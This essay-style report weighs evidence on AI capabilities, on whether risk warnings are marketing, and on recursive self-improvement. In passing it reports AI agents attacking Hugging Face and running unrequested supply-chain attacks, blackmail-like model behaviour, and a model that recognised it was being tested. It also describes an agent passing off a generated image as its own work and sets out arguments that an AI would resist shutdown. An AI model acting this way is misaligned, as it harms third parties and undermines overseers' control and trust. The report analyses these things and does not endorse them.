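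The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes later, although that is a crude measure of quality. The shortage of reviewers may be worse in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects, and 61% had no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment.

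The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported a similar bottleneck in 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A simple formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how both figures for output could be true. If coding is a fraction *f* of the work behind a release, and AI makes it *s* times as fast, output rises by a factor of

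$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

A rise of 180% means *s* is 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work and nothing else got faster, the formula would give 1.30, a rise of 30%. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

If so, the missing releases are evidence against the economic effect of AI, not against its ability to write code. The flat downloads are harder to interpret. The extra software may be worthless, which would count against the AI that helped write it, or people may have no time for more software.

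### Complete jobs

Testing AI on whole projects avoids some of these difficulties, because the result doesn't depend on how well a person and a model work together. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought 240 projects from freelancers and other professionals, covering work such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

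By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Part of the increase came from better software around the models, which let the agents use more than 30 professional applications and added a separate AI critic to check their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, three times the usual amount. The result predates GPT-6 Astra.

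It still means failure on about five projects in six. This is much better evidence for the sceptics than the programming studies, because the agent failed on the quality of its work and not because of a slow reviewer. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. The Center for AI Safety warns that AI could cause human extinction, so it has no obvious reason to make the models look weak.

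Automated scoring can miss this sort of failure. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human judges on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to catch the fake bathroom, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

The index's results are also a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to every kind of work. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long ones in minutes. So a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks may not be able to do a job that would take a musician an afternoon.

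A high score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, either. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that progress on tests like this should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained to represent a whole job. For example, the projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client, which most freelancers would consider a large part of the work.

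Broader evidence suggests that AI's improvement extends beyond a few showpiece tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. It concluded from over 60,000 ratings that ability mostly rises gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't apply to plumbing or most of the bathroom project.

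### Slow organisations and fast attackers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But reorganising work around AI is harder than starting to use it. At the company He and colleagues studied, output took ten months to nearly double after the order to double it, and developers' gains kept growing for at least nine months after they started using AI. Businesses that bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s also had to change how they worked before productivity rose. Very capable models could therefore still have only a weak effect on the economy in 2026.

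These delays give little protection against deliberate harm. A criminal's code doesn't need a colleague's approval, and it doesn't have to be easy to maintain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company, so at least some of their hacking skill worked outside a test.

Ability is harder to judge in biology, because someone has to do the physical work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. It found no significant difference on the main outcome. This counts against the models' ability in real work, since a dangerous assistant would have to give beginners usable instructions. But a trial of that size can miss a moderate benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025. A repeat with 2026 models is hard to find.

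## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Marx quotes him as writing that OpenAI and Anthropic "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI pursue the aims people intend), publicly backed him and stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked companies and governments to slow AI development together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed.

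Six weeks later Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company raised a record sum of more than $107 billion in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of the company. Reuters calculated that their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If talk of extinction raised the share price by even 1%, it made the seven founders about $1.5 billion richer.

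So there is certainly a motive. The marketing claim is that the motive explains the warnings.

### The case for the claim

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, argued at a conference in New Delhi in October that companies have three business reasons to talk up the danger of AI, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The first is that it is "great PR", because people talk about a company that says AI could end the world. The second is that it persuades investors that the technology must be powerful. The third is that it may frighten governments into blocking the free models that undercut companies which have spent billions on training their own. Ng did accept that important engineering work remains to keep AI systems under control.

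Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already coined a name for this habit, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics and journalists who accepted a company's boasts about how powerful its product was, but called the product terrible instead of wonderful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, applies the term to the companies' own staff. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he objects that their fear makes their own work look supremely important and worth almost any investment.

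Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, similarly argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends them as advertising. They imply that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can surely handle everyday tasks like email. Marx adds that stories about "rogue" agents generate press and impress potential investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign against AI harms, says that most companies would pay a great deal for a tenth of the coverage.

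Serazio's version is hard to deny, but it describes the effect of the warnings, while the marketing claim is about why companies give them. If companies warn because it is profitable, profit should help predict who warns, when, and to whom.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

The best precedent is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers wrote about an AI that was too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Between February and November, it also set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

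GPT-2 is the same model that gave no useful advice about the bear in the earlier example. OpenAI was too cautious about releasing it, and that caution attracted more attention than an ordinary release would have. But the warning was about misleading text, not extinction, and OpenAI said at the time that it was partly an experiment in how to release more powerful models later. The episode shows that a company can overstate a danger and benefit from doing so, but it isn't good evidence that OpenAI was lying.

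Restricted releases still make headlines. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later OpenAI began rolling out the restricted version to customers, so the warning was also good publicity for the launch.

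The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with nothing to sell, tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had run comparable tests on GPT-2, so in 2019 the public had to rely on OpenAI's own warning.

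### What Anthropic told investors

If fear attracts investors, a company should emphasise the dangers of its technology in its filing to them. At first sight, Anthropic did. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in a filing of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including its own (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

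But companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. So the length of Anthropic's list isn't much evidence that its warnings are sincere or that they are marketing.

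What Anthropic chose to emphasise is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone, so he has a high standard for an adequate warning. Still, if he is even roughly right, Anthropic was more alarming in its public essays than in its pitch to investors, the opposite of what we would expect from Ng's point about investors.

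Anthropic's growth also gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A company growing that fast can attract investors without warning that AI is dangerous.

The high share price also doesn't mean that investors think the warnings are false. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that if the fears are overblown, shareholders get rich, and if the fears are right, nothing will matter any more. An investor who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction has no reason on that account to prefer a savings account to Anthropic shares, because extinction would make both worthless. We can therefore infer very little from the share price about what investors think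 of the risk.

### Who warns

The fear is much older than the companies. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could outthink people, "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we might be unable to interfere with a fast machine once we had started it, so we had better be sure its purpose was the one we really wanted. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. None of the three had an AI company to promote. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, and Seymour notes that fears like Bostrom's were part of the justification for founding it.

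Commercial interest can't have produced the idea, then, though it could still explain why companies repeat it. A better test is whether people with no shares to sell also give warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to be able to talk freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, both leading AI researchers, have warned of extinction for years. All three signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 100 other professors of AI also signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

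Professors can also gain from giving warnings, since alarming books sell and some donors fund institutes that study the end of the world. But a famous AI researcher who wanted to be rich would do far better to join a company and say nothing. Even some sceptics don't accuse these academics of marketing. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, who calls AI doom a selling point for corporations, grants that Hinton and Russell are not propagandists and that not all predictions are propaganda.

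Coxon's resignation doesn't fit the marketing claim well. NDTV reported in September that he left before his equity had vested, meaning before the shares Anthropic had promised him became his. He resigned about ten weeks before the shares began trading, and it isn't clear how much money he gave up. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, says that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. If so, he wanted to be heard, as most people who resign in public do, but that wouldn't show that Anthropic had prompted him to speak. It would also be odd for the company to commission an accusation that it is gambling with everyone's lives.

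Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so a sceptic can reasonably trust his testimony less. But he too was unflattering about his employer, saying that it is trying to prevent the catastrophe but has not yet solved the problem.

### Who doesn't

Not everyone in the AI business predicts doom, though everyone would if it were simply good publicity. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, and hardly any company gains more from the belief that AI is powerful. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Berlin conference in October that the warnings were "cheap" and "made up", NDTV Profit reports. (Nvidia then bought shares in Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times.) Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Companies also leave extinction out of their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes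 such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI helping people with book clubs and fan letters.

Ng's point about regulation explains this pattern better than his point about publicity. Meta has released several models that anyone can download for free. Nvidia wants to sell its chips as widely as possible, while Amodei has lobbied for limits on chip exports to China. Wilcox argues that Anthropic's business depends on keeping models closed and expensive, and that free models are the greatest threat to it. On this view, each company describes the danger that would justify the laws it wants.

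An equally good explanation is that beliefs shaped the business instead of the other way round. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, so their company would naturally warn more than Nvidia does. Either way, the argument from motive also applies to people who deny the danger. Ng teaches people to use AI for a living, and Huang has as much money at stake as Amodei, so readers who dismiss Amodei because of what he owns would also have to dismiss Huang.

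### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test because the first announcement came from the victim, not from an AI developer with a new model to sell. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then published their own reports.

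The attack happened, whatever one thinks of the other warnings. The victim announced it before knowing who was responsible, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had staged it for publicity. OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation over it, as Axios reported in September.

People can still exaggerate what a real event means. Ng sees "engineering problems to be solved" in the same attack, and compares them to those of early aeroplanes, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also notes that a company that has done damage has a motive unrelated to selling for saying "my rogue AI did it", which is to blame the software instead of the people who ran it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "rogue". But a company trying to escape blame would also have reason to call the attack an ordinary bug, and it is hard to know in advance which story would work better.

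### Pauses and pledges

Companies can easily issue warnings, so what they give up should be better evidence of whether they believe them. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until the 28th. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

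These decisions cost money, and they are hard to explain if OpenAI thought its models were harmless. But they don't show that anyone there fears human extinction. A model that acts outside its instructions is a faulty product, and a company might hold it back because it fears lawsuits or another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court, according to Nolan. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus of possible "political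 backlash" over its views on AI safety. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) adds that the company has no plans to change its behaviour. It seems Anthropic will lose business for some of its principles. But the dispute with the military was over surveillance and weapons rather than extinction risk, and a reputation for principle may also attract customers and staff.

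The sceptics have good evidence of their own. The same month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set for itself on when to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Keeping this pledge would have required a bigger sacrifice than any other Anthropic had made, and the company dropped it before sacrificing much. Mowshowitz adds that, judging by the prospectus, the company won't slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in, and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Coxon described this as the first step on the route to catastrophe.

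Elon Musk is an even clearer example. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems, then announced his own AI company that July.

People can act like this and still believe what they say. They may think, as Seymour describes, that if conscientious people don't build the technology with proper constraints, worse people will build it without them. Somebody who believes this will warn about the race while taking part in it, and will drop a pledge to stop once a rival catches up. The belief would also be convenient for somebody who cared only about money. Outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody holds it sincerely or because it suits them, and the people concerned may not be able to either.

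A clearer test may come from investors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests they find out whether the people who can pause a release at Anthropic could still do so after a missed revenue target. The founders won't be able to blame shareholders, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the public can never outvote them.

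### Lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it guarded support. The governor vetoed the bill.

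This record doesn't fit the simple charge of regulatory capture. A rule that applied only above $100 million would have spared nearly every small competitor and bound the biggest companies, yet OpenAI fought it. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, not from one state, and in September 2026 it did call for mandatory national rules. The critics aren't satisfied, and Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the industry's proposals amount to self-regulation.

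Most likely, these companies are like most large businesses and want rules they can easily meet, while resisting those they can't. That is a good reason not to let them write the law. Their resistance is also hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that their product might kill everyone, unless they think that particular law would have done no good.

### What a biased warning is worth

How much should a motive reduce one's confidence in a warning? Suppose someone starts by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, and then hears an executive warn of one. The executive may be a salesman, who would give the warning whether or not the danger exists. Or he may be an honest expert who gives it only if the danger exists and, to keep things simple, is never wrong. If *s* is the chance that he is a salesman, the probability of danger after the warning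 is

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\,s}$$

| Chance that he is a salesman | Probability of danger after his warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% |

In the top row, the warning is equally likely with or without the danger, so the probability stays at 5%. In the 50% row, the warning is twice as likely if the danger exists, and the probability nearly doubles. A listener who is almost sure that the executive is selling something should hardly change their estimate. No row is below 5%, because a motive can make a warning worthless as evidence but can't make it evidence of safety. Someone who started at 5% and learned that every company was lying would still be at 5%.

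A warning would be reassuring only if companies were less likely to warn when the danger was real. This is possible, since tobacco companies had good evidence that cigarettes caused cancer and denied it for decades. If AI companies were likewise only half as likely to warn when the danger was real as when it wasn't, hearing a warning should lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.6%. But a sceptic who argues this way must also count Huang's denials as evidence of danger.

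The number of people warning is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their warnings are not all independent. Suppose the probability of the danger is 5%, and each warning is twice as likely if the danger exists. One warning would raise the probability to about 9.5%, and a second, independent warning would raise it to about 17%. But Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, and presumably discussed the same evidence and read the same essays. If Hubinger was convinced only by what convinced Coxon, his warning adds almost nothing, and the probability stays at about 9.5%. Hinton and Russell are more independent of Anthropic, though not of each other.

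The assumption that honest experts are never wrong is the least realistic part of the example. People with no motive to mislead can still be mistaken, and their mistakes make warnings less informative in the same way that sales pitches do. Hinton had no obvious reason to mislead anyone when he made his mistaken prediction about radiologists in 2016.

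## Does the danger depend on AI that keeps improving?

Sceptics argue that current methods will soon stop improving. Whether that would make humanity safe depends on how a catastrophe would happen. The best-known route requires AI to improve enormously by taking over AI research.

I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed everybody at intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Those would design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He began his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

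"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that is better at research than its designers may also face harder problems, because the designers have already made the easy improvements.

### Acceleration or fading

Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability makes AI research *r* times as fast, but also makes the next doubling take *d* times as much work. If one doubling takes a time *T*, the next takes

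$$T_{\text{next}} = T\times\frac{d}{r}$$

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are very sensitive to *r* and *d*:

| Speed-up *r* | Extra work *d* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 16 months | 13 years | 50 years |
| 2 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 months | 27 days | under 4 years |

AI improves itself in every row. In the top row, each doubling makes research 50% faster, yet progress still slows. In the bottom row, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into four years. That is physically impossible, so at some point *d* would have to rise or *r* fall. The danger depends on how capable AI has become when that happens.

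The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the fading would start early. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he mostly argues that *d* is large. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the difficulty lies in the problem, not in the people working on it.

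Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as building chip factories and generating electricity. More computing power may also add little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

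He challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced the following year, is a candidate, although the computation used in training has also risen exponentially. His warning about extending such curves still holds. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well but predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

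These objections are strong against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but weaker against a short burst. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A burst that took AI from slightly worse than the best human hackers to much better would be short by his standards but could still be dangerous.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

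In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The scale runs from 0, where people work without AI, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none was at level 5.

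According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. A company that uses its own product to measure that product's importance deserves some suspicion. But lenient grading alone would hardly explain such a steep rise, unless it also became more lenient over those six months.

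In the same month, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain may be larger. But The Decoder reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

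Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies added no more researchers or computers. Their rough condition for it is

$$1\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1$$

The 1 is the return to research. They estimate that companies' research inputs and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the two have grown at the same rate. The 6.5 converts efficiency into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The unknown *ε* is how much each extra point raises research productivity, and it has to be at least 0.15, or 15% per point.

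Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening.

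The recent gain per point may be higher than that average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is already above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing. METR added that research could speed up substantially, and dangerously, before AI does all of it.

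The feedback could also produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. Suppose two parts of training cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further work on the cheaper part would save almost nothing. The acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics.

### Can agents do the research itself?

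Much AI research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

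The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults.

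Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Two members of the team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had also argued publicly that AI will change the world slowly. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing what to work on. The team hasn't yet reported results for stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.

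Opinions differ on whether this gap will close soon. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, found that experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, though the workshop concluded that the possibility justified preparing now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. For now, AI is speeding up AI research, but there is no good evidence of runaway improvement.

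### If current methods stall

A stall wouldn't remove the abilities models already have. A finished model is a file that people can copy and keep using, and they can get more out of it with a better harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games showed. Criminals and governments are still learning what these systems can do, so attacks could increase for some years after progress stopped. Defenders would benefit from a stall too, because they could use the same models to find and fix the flaws attackers were looking for.

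Serious harm is still much less severe than existential catastrophe. If AI stayed near today's level permanently, it would be very unlikely to cause human extinction, and the sceptics' argument that a ceiling makes us safe would be fairly good. But that argument requires the ceiling to be both low and permanent, and the evidence doesn't establish either.

A ceiling on current methods limits AI only until somebody finds better ones, and far more people are looking for them now, with far more money, than in the years before backpropagation. Yann LeCun has founded a company to build something to replace language models. If he is right that they are a dead end and his company succeeds, AI will keep improving even though current methods have a ceiling.

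Nothing, including the proofs of AI's limits, shows that a ceiling would lie below human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence in a small, efficient machine, though this doesn't show how to build one. A ceiling at the level of a good human expert would be less reassuring than it sounds, because companies can run many copies of an AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August.

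Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure of a low and permanent ceiling and thinks there is no danger if it exists, but would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Their overall estimate should be 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. To get down to 0.1%, they would have to be 99% sure of the ceiling.

Some arguments for catastrophe do depend on runaway improvement. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that one project could gain a decisive lead because its AI might become superintelligent within days or months. Thorstad points out that, without such a jump, rivals have time to compete and everyone else has time to react. People who still expect a catastrophe must explain how AI with more ordinary abilities could cause one, and why preventing it can't wait. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe.

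The level at which AI stalls makes a big difference to the other arguments:

| Route to catastrophe | AI stalls near today's level | AI stalls at the level of human experts |
|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system suddenly overtakes everyone | Almost impossible | Very unlikely |
| People hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back | Unlikely, because AI still needs so much supervision | Possible |
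| A small group uses AI to seize power permanently | Possible, but it would still need many willing helpers | More likely, because AI could replace many of them |
| Someone uses AI to help make a pathogen | Possible, though extinction is unlikely | More likely |

These are judgements rather than measurements. But the last two routes require bad intentions only from people, not from a machine, so doubts about superintelligence do little to rule them out.

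### AI as a normal technology

Many sceptics don't rely on a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed version of this position in April 2025, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that even very fast progress in the laboratory would reach the world slowly enough for people to adapt. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and, in fields such as medicine, show that it is safe. People and institutions then have to change how they work.

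Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI system has only the power people give it, and they expect supervising AI to make up more and more of human work. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They answer that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable on smaller tasks, where such an absurdly literal reading of its instructions would be obvious.

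The usual reply is that a system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. To do that, it would have to recognise when it is being tested, and in 2025 testers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it probably was. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem for the people who test models. They may be right, but testers would then have to keep improving their methods as models improve.

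AI companies also adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, and they already leave most of the supervision of their AI to automated systems. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further checks, and that only about 50 of these reach a person.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do essentially everything that people can, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm depends partly on their forecast that AI won't get there soon.

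### Would a machine want power?

LeCun has a different reason for calm. In a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans evolved that urge because our ancestors lived in groups where status helped them survive and have children. They concluded that a machine, which has no such history, will want to dominate only if somebody builds it that way.

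Stuart Russell replied that a machine could seek power without any such urge. If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is some chance that a person will switch it off on the way, preventing this would make the coffee more likely to arrive. The robot could therefore resist being switched off without fearing death or hating anyone. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

One can put a rough number on it. Suppose a system can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among *n* others. If its goal ranks all the outcomes at random, the chance that shutdown comes top is

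$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With nine other outcomes, staying on is better for 90% of possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in 2021.

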